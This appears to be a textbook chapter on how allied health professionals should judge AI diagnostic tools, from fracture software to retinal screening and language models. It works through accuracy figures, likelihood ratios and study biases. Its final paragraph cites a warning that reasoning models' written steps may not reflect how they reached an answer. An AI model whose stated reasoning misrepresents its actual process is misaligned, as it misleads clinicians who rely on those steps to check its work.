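Suppose a hospital runs such a program on 100 X-rays with a fracture and 100 without. The program labels 80 of the X-rays with a fracture "positive" and 10 "doubt". It labels 3 of those without a fracture "positive" and 6 "doubt". Staff who act only on "positive" find 80 fractures and raise 3 false alarms. If they also act on "doubt", they find 90 fractures and raise 9 false alarms. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and specificity falls from 97% to 91%, with no change to the software.

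A score of 90% can be read as a 90% chance that the patient has a fracture only if the developers checked the scores against similar patients. In a clinic where fractures are rarer than in the developers' test images, a smaller share of the high-scoring X-rays will show one.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, gives an example of each. Clinical experts explain that new bone can form around a broken wrist within two weeks, so a patient whose fracture was missed may need a different operation. A false alarm at the hip would usually lead to a CT or MRI scan rather than needless surgery. Examples like these favour a low threshold for fractures, provided the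 hospital can cope with the extra scans.

Many researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. AUC is a fair way to compare two models, but a clinic still has to pick a threshold.

### Torn ligaments on MRI

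de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists*, pooled 31 studies of models that look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament. The pooled sensitivity was 94% and the specificity 93%. In four of the studies, radiologists had interpreted the same images as the model. The models reached 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity in those four, and the radiologists 85% and 90%. The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

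Nine months earlier, *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* (Gill, Haq and colleagues, 2025) had found sensitivity and specificity of about 91% across 36 studies and 52 models. It too found no significant difference from clinicians on either measure. Many of the same studies are in both reviews, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both searches ended in late 2024, so neither review covers the newest models.

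Results varied widely around these averages. De Oliveira and colleagues report an I² of 84.6% for sensitivity and 92.0% for specificity. I² is the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain. In the review by Gill and colleagues, sensitivity ranged from 65% to 100%. One model had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 97%, while another had 98% and 80%. The second may have used a lower threshold for a positive result or been tested on easier scans. A clinic that wants to buy a program needs results for that program, preferably on scans from the clinic's own machines.

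The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the models are as good as radiologists. There were only four studies, and one of them, judging by its title, tested a model on side-view knee X-rays rather than MRI scans. De Oliveira and colleagues also cite an earlier review of joint MRI in which specialist musculoskeletal radiologists did better than most models in direct comparisons.

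Results also depend on the reference standard, meaning the diagnosis that counts as correct. De Oliveira and colleagues accepted three: surgery, agreement between expert radiologists or surgeons, and the labels in public collections of scans, which come from clinical reports. Gill and colleagues found that 10 of the 52 models were tested against arthroscopy, 19 against clinicians' judgement, and 22 against ready-labelled collections, often with no clear account of where the labels came from. If a radiologist's opinion defines the right answer, a model that spots a tear the radiologist missed is marked wrong. Arthroscopy avoids this problem, but only some patients have it, usually those whose surgeon already has good reason to suspect damage. Models tested against arthroscopy did at least as well as the rest, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 94%.

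Many of the studies drew on the same public collection, MRNet, so the pooled figures may count some patients more than once. De Oliveira and colleagues also warn of data leakage, where test images end up in the training data. The model can then do well by recognising scans it has already processed. The best protection is a test on patients from another hospital, but only 8 of the 36 studies in the review by Gill and colleagues included one. That review also found signs of publication bias in the specificity figures, so studies with poor results may have gone unpublished. For these reasons, the figures of 94% and 93% are probably somewhat too high.

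### The same scan result in two patients

Even if we accept those two figures, the meaning of a positive result still depends on the pre-test probability, as it did with the Lachman test. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.94 / 0.07, or about 13, and the negative likelihood ratio is 0.06 / 0.93, or about 0.06. We can compare two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people with knee pain. In the first, everyone twisted the knee and it swelled, but the examination was inconclusive, and the probability of a torn ligament is 20%. In the second, the pain came on slowly without an injury, the knee feels stable, and the probability is 2%.

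| | Twisted, swollen knee | Slow onset, stable knee |
|---|---|---|
| Torn ligaments per 1,000 people | 200 | 20 |
| Tears the model finds | 188 | 19 |
| False alarms | 56 | 69 |
| Probability of a tear after a positive result | 77% | 22% |
| Probability of a tear after a negative result | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The model is equally accurate in both groups, but a positive result is right about three times out of four in the first group and wrong nearly four times out of five in the second. Software that receives only the images can't account for which group a patient belongs to, but the physiotherapist can, because she took the history and examined the knee.

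For the footballer, the examination matters even more when the model's result is negative. Her history and a positive Lachman test had put the probability of a tear at 84%. A positive result from the model would raise that to about 99%, which hardly changes anything. A negative result would lower it to 26%, so about one in four patients like her with a negative result would still have a tear, and her physiotherapist would be wrong to tell her the ligament is fine. The calculation assumes that the hand test and the scan go wrong for unrelated reasons, which may not hold for a partial tear that is hard both to feel and to see.

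With the lower figures from the four head-to-head studies, the positive likelihood ratio is 10. The probabilities after a positive result are then 71% and 17%, so the conclusion does not depend on the model's exact accuracy.

### Fracture software with and without a clinician

Fracture software needs a different kind of test, because hospitals use it to help staff who are already looking at the X-ray. In the usual design, called a reader study, clinicians interpret a set of old X-rays once with the software and once without. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 such studies. The software raised physicians' sensitivity from 73% to 87%, while specificity stayed about the same at 94% and 95%. Junior doctors gained 21 percentage points in sensitivity. Senior doctors gained 10, though that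 estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

These results come from rather artificial conditions. Zhang and colleagues judged that 17 of the 28 studies in their full review had a high risk of bias in patient selection, in many cases because the researchers had chosen samples in which fractures were far more common than in practice. In 12 of the 28, the reference standard was mainly the opinion of experts looking at the same kind of plain X-ray. A fracture that doesn't show on an X-ray would count as no fracture, so missing it wouldn't be recorded as an error for either the doctors or the software.

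Physiotherapists and radiographers took part in FRACT-AI, a study at five NHS trusts in southern England. According to ISRCTN's *FRACT-AI* (2024), its trial registry entry, the plan was for 18 clinicians to interpret 500 adult X-rays, half of them with a fracture. Six professions were each to be represented by one junior, one mid-career and one senior clinician. At least two specialist radiologists reviewed each X-ray to establish the right answer. The clinicians read the X-rays alone, then again with BoneView at least a month later.

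ISRCTN published the results in January 2026, without peer review, in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*. With the software, the clinicians' sensitivity for fractures rose from 81.5% to 85.5% and their specificity from 84.2% to 90.9%. Out of 100 patients with no fracture, they would have wrongly diagnosed a fracture in about 16 without the software and about 9 with it. They took about 43 seconds per case either way.

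The table shows each profession's AUC for dislocations as well as fractures. The researchers calculated it from the clinicians' confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Profession | AUC alone | AUC with BoneView |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Trauma and orthopaedic surgeons | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Emergency nurse practitioners | 86.3% | 91.9% |
| Physiotherapists | 89.5% | 91.9% |
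| Reporting radiographers | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| General radiologists | 92.1% | 93.8% |

The professions that scored lowest without the software improved most with it, and all six then scored within three points of one another. The reporting radiographers, who interpret X-rays for a living, had almost no room to improve. Without the software, the physiotherapists did better than the emergency physicians and the surgeons, but with three people in each group this could easily be chance. The physiotherapists' sensitivity and specificity are best ignored because the paper reports the same figures for the nurse practitioners, probably through a copying error.

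BoneView on its own had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 89.7% for fractures, almost the same as the clinicians who used it. So the study gives little evidence that a clinician and the program together do better than the program alone, at least when the clinician can't examine the patient. Another weakness is that everyone used the software in the second round, so anything they learned from the first 500 X-rays would inflate its apparent benefit. The registry also lists 16 final participants, while the results describe 18. DecenTrialz's *AI Assisted Detection of Fractures on X-Rays (FRACT-AI)* lists Gleamer as a collaborating sponsor.

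The outcome was different in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children with osteogenesis imperfecta*, a study of children with brittle bone disease. The software alone was right in 74.8% of examinations and the radiologists alone in 83.4%, but radiologists who used the software were right in 90.7%. The software wrongly flagged 18 of the 42 examinations without a fracture. The radiologists must have rejected many of these false alarms, since their own fell from about 10 to 5 when they used the software. The radiologists and the software evidently made different mistakes, and the radiologists were good enough to tell which of the software's suggestions to ignore.

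### Results from routine use

In January 2025, NICE allowed hospitals in England to use four AI programs for detecting fractures (BoneView, RBfracture, Rayvolve and TechCare Alert) for two years while the companies collect more evidence. In the main studies it considered, sensitivity rose from 61% to 74% with BoneView, from 74% to 83% with RBfracture and from 79% to 94% with Rayvolve. With TechCare Alert it rose only from 92% to 95%, but its users were radiologists, who had less room to improve.

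The committee had doubts about these gains. None of the studies took place in British urgent care, and in some of them the software's output had helped determine which answers counted as correct. Clinical experts thought the unassisted clinicians had done worse than they would at work, where they can talk to the patient and press on the sore spot. If so, the studies exaggerate how much the software helps. The committee also worried that staff who rely on a fracture program will look less carefully for other conditions, and suggested that they interpret the X-ray themselves before they see the software's result.

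Gurabi and colleagues studied a Budapest hospital that gave its radiologists BoneView, a fracture-detection program, and let them decide when to use it. The radiologists found 89.1% of fractures in two weeks of November 2023, before the program arrived, and 89.9% in two weeks of February 2024, when it was available. The improvement was not significant. The program by itself found 93.5% of the February fractures, including 57 missing from the radiologists' reports, while the radiologists found 37 that the program missed.

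Nobody recorded when the radiologists opened the software's results, so they may have rejected those 57 suggestions or never seen them. It therefore isn't clear that they should have followed the software more often. The comparison between the two periods is also weak, because the program's own sensitivity was 87.8% in November and nearly six points higher in February. The researchers suggest that the program became more effective in routine use, but showing its output to a radiologist can't help it find more fractures. A likelier explanation is that the February fractures were easier to see, in which case the radiologists should have improved even without help.

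Two of the Budapest patients show that examination findings can mislead a clinician or justify more imaging. A 44-year-old man had a swollen, tender ankle after kicking a stone. The program marked a fracture, but the fragment was a small extra bone that some people are born with, which an experienced reader can recognise by its smooth edge. The tenderness would have misled a clinician because it was in the same place as the program's mark. A 41-year-old woman had pain at one spot in her wrist. Neither the program nor the radiologist found the small fracture there, and a specialist identified it only on later review. When pain is as localised as hers, a clinician has reason to repeat the imaging even after two negative readings.

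Gurabi and colleagues cite a prospective study with similar results from working hospitals. It tested three commercial programs, and radiologists worked faster and felt more confident but did not detect significantly more fractures. These hospital studies all involved radiologists, however, and the reader studies suggest that less specialised staff have more to gain.

An NHS trial that began recruiting in January 2026 should help to answer this. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how emergency departments and minor injury units in four trusts switch RBfracture on and off in alternate months for half a year. The main question is whether fewer patients have unnecessary contact with the health service, such as a recall for a missed fracture or a fracture clinic appointment for a bone that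 isn't broken. This is much closer to what patients care about than sensitivity is. The radiologists who write the final reports can see the software's boxes, so its mistakes may carry over into the standard that the researchers use to judge it. Employees of Radiobotics, which makes RBfracture, co-wrote both the trial protocol and *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence support* (Bachmann, Gunes and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the RBfracture figures that NICE considered.

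### When the abnormality is real but not the cause

A program that found every worn disc and torn cartilage without error could still identify the wrong cause of a patient's pain, because many people without pain have the same abnormalities. Brinjikji, Luetmer and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic literature review of imaging features of spinal degeneration in asymptomatic populations*, combined scans of 3,110 people without back pain. Signs of disc degeneration were present in 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds, and bulging discs in 30% and 84%.

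About 60% of pain-free 50-year-olds have a bulging disc, which limits how useful even a perfect scan can be in finding the cause of back pain. Suppose that everyone whose pain comes from a bulge has one on the scan, and that people whose pain has another cause have bulges as often as pain-free people do. Finding a bulge in a 50-year-old with back pain then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.6, or 1.7. If the physiotherapist had put the probability that a bulging disc was to blame at 20%, this finding would raise it only to 29%. Better software can't improve on this, because the limit comes from how common bulges are.

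Englund, Guermazi and colleagues (2008), in *Incidental meniscal findings on knee MRI in middle-aged and elderly persons*, scanned the knees of 991 people aged 50 to 90 from the general population. Of those with a torn meniscus, 61% had had no pain, aching or stiffness in the previous month. An AI program may therefore correctly mark a tear in a 65-year-old's knee and still lead her towards an operation she doesn't need.

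A finding is more convincing when it matches the patient's history and symptoms. A bulging disc is a good explanation for leg pain if it presses on the nerve that supplies the numb part of the foot, but a poor one if it is on the other side. The footballer's torn ligament is consistent with the pop, the rapid swelling and the knee that gives way, but the scan doesn't settle her treatment. Gill and colleagues point out that a tear that looks partial can still leave the knee unstable enough to need surgery, while interest in treating some torn ligaments without an operation is growing. Someone has to test her knee and watch her turn on it to find out how stable it is.

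The same caution applies to ultrasound, which some physiotherapists do themselves. Dhumale and colleagues cite a model that grades bony spurs in ultrasound images of the hand. Its grades agreed with an expert's slightly more closely than experts had agreed with one another in earlier work. This suggests it can grade spurs reliably in good images, but a beginner who holds the probe at a poor angle may produce worse ones. If a patient's thumb hurts only when she grips a jar, the physiotherapist still has to find out whether the pain comes from the joint with the spur or from a tendon beside it.

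## AI in speech, hearing, sight, foot and daily-living assessment

Speech and language therapists, audiologists, optometrists, podiatrists and occupational therapists also have AI tools for assessing patients. Many of these tools analyse images, as fracture-detection models do, while others analyse sound or movement. The evidence is very uneven. Researchers have tested retinal software on more than 200,000 screening visits, but some speech studies involve only one or three patients.

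### Recorded speech

A speech and language therapist who suspects a speech disorder asks the person to read words, name pictures or repeat sentences. She judges which sounds are wrong and how much an ordinary listener would understand. Speech recognition software can turn a recording of this into text and compare it with the words the person was supposed to say. The usual measure is:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original

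If someone reads a ten-word sentence aloud and the software gets one word wrong and leaves out another, the word error rate is 20%.

If a child says "tat" instead of "cat", the therapist needs a record of the "t", but ordinary dictation software is designed to write the intended word, "cat". Developers can adapt the software by training it further. In *Usefulness of Automatic Speech Recognition Assessment of Children With Speech Sound Disorders*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) further trained a model that had learned from 436,000 hours of adult speech in 128 languages, then compared its results with those of therapists on two standard Korean tests.

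Adults with dysarthria, whose speech is slurred or weak because of damage to the nerves or brain, are harder for the software to assess. *Automated Assessment of Word- and Sentence-Level Speech Intelligibility* attributes its inconsistent accuracy to the wide differences among these speakers and the small number of recordings available for training. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, eight untrained listeners transcribed recordings of three patients. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, made fewer errors than most of the listeners when the dysarthria was mild. It made more errors when the dysarthria was moderate or severe, but still no more than some of the listeners.

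Speech recognition software can also recognise a patient's words better than people can. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* describes software tailored to one person with severely slurred speech and aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The software recognised 72.7% of 936 spoken words, while 12 rehabilitation professionals recognised an average of 56.8% in a smaller sample. It could help the patient communicate, but its score would overestimate how well other people understand them.

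The same patient's results show why the therapist still has to find the cause of an error. The software recognised 84.1% of the patient's words with only a spoken prompt and 54.6% with only a picture. Someone with aphasia may fail to find the word for a picture, while someone with dysarthria may know the word but be unable to pronounce it clearly. Both problems can produce the same wrong word in a transcript, but they need different therapy.

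All this evidence on adults is at the laboratory stage. Studies of one or three patients are too small to show whether the software makes more errors with some accents or languages.

### X-ray videos of swallowing

In many countries, speech and language therapists also assess swallowing, which a stroke, Parkinson's disease or dementia can impair. In a videofluoroscopic study, the patient swallows food and drink of several thicknesses, mixed with barium to show up on X-ray video. Clinicians call it penetration when some of this material enters the airway but stays above the vocal cords, and aspiration when it passes below them. Aspiration can cause pneumonia. Each video has hundreds of frames, and examiners often replay it several times and still disagree.

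Developers have usually tested their programs only on patients from their own hospital. But in *Multi-Center Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Video Analysis Platform for Automatic Evaluation*, Jeong, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a model at one Korean hospital and tested it on 138 videos from two other hospitals. The model examines every frame of a video and draws a box where it detects penetration or aspiration. If its confidence is below 0.65, the program treats the swallow as normal. The reference standard was the agreed opinion of three rehabilitation doctors, each with more than 15 years' experience of swallowing disorders.

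The model classified 80.4% of the videos correctly. Jeong and colleagues report a "precision" of 90.2% for aspiration, 78.3% for penetration and 63.3% for normal swallows. Precision usually means the share of a model's positive results that are correct, but these figures are probably the share of each group that the model labelled correctly. Applied to the 61 patients with aspiration, 47 with penetration and 30 with neither, they give about 111 correct labels out of 138, which matches the overall accuracy. If that interpretation is right, the model found a problem in 11 of the 30 people who swallowed safely. A therapist who relied on it might restrict these patients' diets or recommend tube feeding unnecessarily.

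The model was right on only 61.5% of 62 videos from its own hospital that it had not been trained on. Models usually do worse at other hospitals than at their own, so the better result elsewhere may reflect a different mix of patients and might not hold at a fourth hospital. The researchers also used only 309 of the 2,343 videos they had collected for development and 138 of 211 for the outside test. They left out many difficult videos, including those of patients who had severe trouble moving food out of the mouth or whose earlier surgery obscured the view. A clinic can't turn these patients away, and therapists may most want a second opinion on them.

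*Detecting Airway Invasion in Variable-Length Videofluoroscopic Swallowing Studies* (Abdolmotalleby, Reinhardt and Van Daele, 2025) describes a model that analyses short runs of frames, so it can detect movement as well as position. On 1,154 video sequences from 107 people, it had a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 79.5%. The researchers split the sequences into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. This makes good use of limited data but doesn't show how the model would perform on another hospital's equipment.

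Clinicians can assess swallowing without X-rays by passing a thin camera through the nose to view the throat. *Artificial intelligence and image processing framework for automated airway invasion detection* reports a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% for aspiration in 60 such videos. Other researchers use microphones or sensors to screen for swallowing disorders. *Current Technological Advances in Dysphagia Screening* covers 24 such studies, with accuracy between 71.2% and 99%. In 17 of them, fewer than 60 participants had a swallowing disorder, so the highest figures may be largely due to chance.

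Even a correct label leaves out much of what the therapist needs. In the Korean study, a single frame showing aspiration was enough to classify the whole examination as aspiration. But a patient who aspirates water may swallow yoghurt safely, and advice on what to eat depends on that difference. The therapist can use the program's boxes to find the frame, then check what the patient was swallowing. The therapist also has to work out why the patient aspirated, for instance because the swallow started too late or the throat muscles were weak, and whether a change of posture would help. Some patients would rather accept a risk of pneumonia than stop eating, so the therapist needs to ask what the patient prefers.

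### Hearing tests and eardrum images

In the standard hearing test, an audiologist plays tones of different pitches and records the quietest level at which the person hears each one. She plays them first through headphones and then through a small vibrator on the bone behind the ear, which sends sound directly to the inner ear. If someone needs 45 decibels through the headphones but only 10 through the bone, their inner ear works well and something in the outer or middle ear must be blocking the sound, which is called conductive hearing loss. If they need 45 both ways, the problem is in the inner ear or the hearing nerve, and the loss is sensorineural.

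Software can sort hearing test results into conductive, sensorineural and mixed losses. *Bridging the Translational Gap in Artificial Intelligence for Otology and Neurotology* describes its technical performance as encouraging, but notes that the test alone does not establish the cause. A conductive loss may come from wax, fluid or a hole in the eardrum, and the audiologist has to look in the ear to tell which.

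Another test measures how well a person can repeat words played to them. *Automating Speech Audiometry in Quiet and in Noise* compares scoring by speech recognition with scoring by hand in people with normal and impaired hearing. If the software fails to recognize a correct answer because the patient has a strong accent or slurred speech, it will wrongly record that the patient misheard the word.

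Audiologists, like GPs, examine the eardrum, and image models can classify photographs or videos of it as, for example, normal, acutely infected, or with fluid behind it. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* cites a video model that detected acute infection with 93.8% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity on its developers' own data. It also cites a model that classified 2,964 images of several ear diseases with 88.7% accuracy. *Development and Validation of a CNN-Based Diagnostic Pipeline* puts the accuracy of ear specialists at around 70%, but that figure does not come from the same images, so the comparison doesn't prove that the software is better.

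*Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis* points out that most of these models rely on images alone and many come from a single centre. Relying on still images is a particular problem when there is fluid behind the eardrum, because the main sign is reduced eardrum movement, which a photograph can't show. A clinician can test for this by puffing air into the ear, and *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* cites a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 80% for this method. If a child has stopped answering when called, the audiologist also has to measure how much the fluid affects hearing and consider whether the child just wasn't paying attention.

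### Photographs and scans of the retina

The evidence is strongest for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. In its most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed, which may cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina regularly, and in England up to three trained graders assess the images. Software could reduce this work by identifying patients with no sign of disease, so that graders look only at the rest.

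*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight systems on photographs from 202,886 visits to a screening programme in north-east London. The researchers had invited the makers of 25 systems, and eight agreed to take part. None of the systems had been trained on these images, and the companies could not see the human grades. The reference standard was the final human grade of the patient's worse eye, and the main question was whether the disease was serious enough for a referral.

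The sensitivity figures in the table exclude visits with images the graders could not assess, and the false positives are a percentage of the visits where no referral was needed.

| System | Sensitivity | False positives | Sensitivity: White / Black / south Asian | Sensitivity: under 30 / 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.1 / 98.2 / 98.6% | 99.8 / 97.9% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 97.8 / 98.5 / 98.3% | 99.2 / 97.5% |
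| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 96.4 / 94.2 / 96.1% | 97.3 / 93.7% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 92.4 / 87.4 / 89.3% | 97.3 / 85.2% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 91.0 / 83.9 / 86.4% | 79.4 / 88.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 87.8 / 85.3 / 87.1% | 92.3 / 82.2% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 82.5 / 84.0 / 84.6% | 90.2 / 76.2% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 87.6 / 80.3 / 82.8% | 89.8 / 81.9% |

Human graders in England must reach a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Of the eight systems, only Remidio meets both, but a false positive from the software matters less than one from a human grader because it leads to another look at the photographs rather than a hospital appointment. Out of 1,000 visits, about 122 involve referable disease. NEC would find 120 of these but also flag 610 of the other visits, saving the graders only about a quarter of their work. Remidio would find 106,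 missing 16, and flag 168 of the other visits, saving almost three-quarters of the work.

Most of the missed patients had mild retinopathy with changes near the centre of the retina. Each of the eight systems found at least 95.8% of proliferative disease. Adding a basic eyesight test and flagging everyone who could read no better than the 6/12 line on the eye chart raised the lowest sensitivity from 84% to 87%. Human graders in London already have the eyesight result, but the software had only the photographs.

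The Retmarker and DRISTi systems were both about seven percentage points less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients, but they also gave Black patients fewer false positives (24% compared with 33% for Retmarker, and 38% compared with 54% for DRISTi). We would expect this pattern if the same threshold were in effect stricter for Black patients. EyeArt had almost equal sensitivity in the two groups but gave Black patients more false positives, 48% compared with 36%. For the more severe grades, sensitivity usually differed by less than two percentage points between groups, which is why Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems show no systematic bias by ethnicity. That conclusion is fair for the patients at greatest risk, but the larger gaps in milder disease still matter when a clinic chooses between the systems.

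Age made more difference, with MONA detecting 90.2% of referable disease in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's photographs less clear, which also affects human graders. In a separate check of 5,773 visits with active proliferative disease, the first grader recognised the need for referral in 99.4% of the youngest patients and 91.7% of the oldest.

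This is a much better test than most in this field, but its reference standard is imperfect. A second grader checks only 10% of the photographs that the first grader considers free of retinopathy, so some of the software's apparent false positives may be disease that the first grader missed. The eight companies also chose to take part, and companies with weaker systems may have decided not to. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments on screening, did not yet recommend automated grading when it opened a consultation on the evidence in May 2026 (UK NSC, 2026). Scotland has used an older, rule-based program since 2011.

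Smaller studies can be misleading about safety. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested the DAIRET system on 1,051 patients. The system found all 25 referable cases, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. None of the patients had severe or proliferative disease, and specificity was lower in people under 65.

Optometrists increasingly use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images a cross-section of the retina with light. The UK trial HERMES tested two ways of improving their referrals. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, randomly assigned 26 optometry practices either to refer as usual or to send the scans to a hospital specialist for remote review. Under usual care, 24 of 38 urgent referrals were unnecessary,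 compared with 1 of 27 with remote review.

The researchers also ran an AI model from Moorfields Eye Hospital and DeepMind on the scans, using an independent judgement of who needed referral as the reference standard. The model could process scans from only 204 of 396 people. It detected 96% of those who needed a referral, but its specificity was 20%, so it would also have referred four out of five people who didn't need one. The positive likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.80, or 1.2, so a recommendation to refer gives the optometrist almost no information. For urgent referrals, specificity was 90% but sensitivity was only 74%. The model did worse than the hospital specialists and about as well as the optometrists. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the specialists used judgement where the model followed fixed rules.

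AI may be better suited to narrower tasks. Insight's *AI OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial* describes software that checks only for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. In 603 patients, the software had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7%. In a later randomised trial of 276 patients whose screening had suggested the disease, it reduced unnecessary referrals without missing any cases.

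However, people usually visit an optometrist because they can't see well, rather than to be checked for one particular disease. A woman with mild retinopathy may be struggling to read because of a cataract or old glasses, so the optometrist has to test her sight and examine the rest of the eye before concluding that the retina is the cause.

### Photographs of foot ulcers

Diabetes can also damage the nerves and arteries of the feet, so a small wound can go unnoticed and heal badly. Podiatrists need to know whether such an ulcer is infected and whether the foot has a poor blood supply (ischaemia). Image models are designed to detect infection and ischaemia from a photograph.

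Models for assessing diabetic foot ulcers have high reported accuracy, but the results come mostly from laboratory studies. *Clinical applications of machine learning for infection assessment in diabetic foot ulcers* describes an early model that recognised infection with about 73% accuracy and ischaemia with 90%, and a later one that reached 98% for infection. *Advances in Image-Based Diagnosis of Diabetic Foot Ulcers Using Deep Learning* notes that most studies rely on images from one centre or a private collection. Gong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental value of a cross-dataset ulcer-region prior for infection and ischaemia classification*, had 5,955 labelled images and guarded against data leakage by never splitting similar images between training and testing, but even they did not test their model on patients from elsewhere.

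The labels are another concern, as with scans, because an expert may have judged an ulcer infected from the photograph alone. According to *Diabetic Foot Ulcers Detection Model Using a Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks–Vision Transformers*, clinicians usually diagnose infection using symptoms, bacterial cultures and blood markers, and ischaemia using blood flow measurements. A podiatrist can also feel for pulses and warmth, smell the wound and probe its depth. An infection that has reached the bone may not be visible on the surface.

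Foot ulcer models also work less well on darker skin, according to 2025 research cited in the review of image-based diagnosis, but the review gives no figures. For skin lesions, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found an AUC of 89% for lighter skin and 82% for darker skin across six studies. The skin-lesion models also did worse on smartphone pictures (81%) than in specialist clinics (90%). Foot ulcer models could have a similar gap between skin tones, since redness around a wound is harder to see on dark skin, but someone needs to measure it.

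A correct diagnosis of infection doesn't explain why the ulcer formed, so the podiatrist also has to check the patient's shoes, how they walk and whether they can feel their feet. Otherwise, the wound may come back after the antibiotics have worked.

### Sensors and cameras during daily tasks

Occupational therapists have the least evidence to draw on. *Occupational therapists' perceptions of artificial intelligence* describes most AI work relevant to the profession as developmental or experimental, with little of it in routine use.

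The tools most relevant to daily-living assessment record people doing everyday tasks. *Sensor-based motion analysis for dementia detection* found that 6 of 23 studies used such tasks, while the rest relied on tests such as walking or balance. In one of the six, a video system monitored 12 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with mild cognitive impairment and 14 healthy people as they made tea, watered plants, organised medication and wrote a cheque. It detected mistakes, delays and missed steps. The study's 49 participants, split into three groups, were enough to show that the method is feasible but too few to give a reliable error rate. They also followed a script, so they didn't have to decide what to do next, which is one of the hardest parts of daily life for many people with dementia.

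*Artificial Intelligence in the Evaluation and Intervention of Developmental Coordination Disorder* describes toys with built-in sensors that predict an unusually clumsy child's score on a standard test of fine movement, and video software that distinguishes these children's walking from that of healthy children. The therapist still has to find out what the child struggles with at school and at home, since one child may need help with handwriting while another with the same score needs help getting dressed.

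When a camera records that someone skipped a step while making tea, the person may have forgotten the step, failed to see the kettle, avoided lifting it because of a sore wrist, or never made tea that way. The therapist can ask them, or let them try again in their own kitchen.

### From a sign to a difficulty

The tools used in all five professions usually detect one sign, but patients need someone to explain a difficulty in their lives. Suppose a 78-year-old man with diabetes has been losing weight since his stroke. Software correctly finds penetration in his swallowing video, a sensorineural hearing loss, referable retinopathy and an infected foot ulcer, and a camera records that he leaves out steps when preparing a meal. None of these results explains the weight loss. An occupational therapist who visits him at home learns that he can't read the cooker dial and finds it painful to stand,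 so he has stopped cooking and lives on dry biscuits, which make him cough. He didn't mention this at the clinic because he couldn't hear the questions.

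## Language models and automated triage

The tools described so far each analyse one kind of image, recording or sensor signal. A large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer in ordinary language, can work with everything in a patient's notes. If the footballer's physiotherapist types in the history and the result of the Lachman test, a model such as the one behind ChatGPT will list likely diagnoses, give reasons and suggest what to do next. Patients can also type in their own symptoms. Parts of the NHS also use an automated clinic to decide which patients with back pain need to see a human clinician.

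### From written notes to a ranked list

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "twisted her knee, felt a pop, swelled within two hours", the words "anterior cruciate ligament tear" are a likely continuation, because they often follow such descriptions in the training text.

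A model asked for a ranked list of diagnoses usually begins with the one most strongly associated with the notes. It doesn't normally start from a pre-test probability and multiply the odds by likelihood ratios. It produces a figure such as "80% likely" for a tear in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure needs checking against real patients, as a fracture program's score does. Models also usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same notes can produce different lists.

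Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it easier for a physiotherapist to spot a mistake. But Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner warn in *Intelligence without intuition* (2026) that these steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

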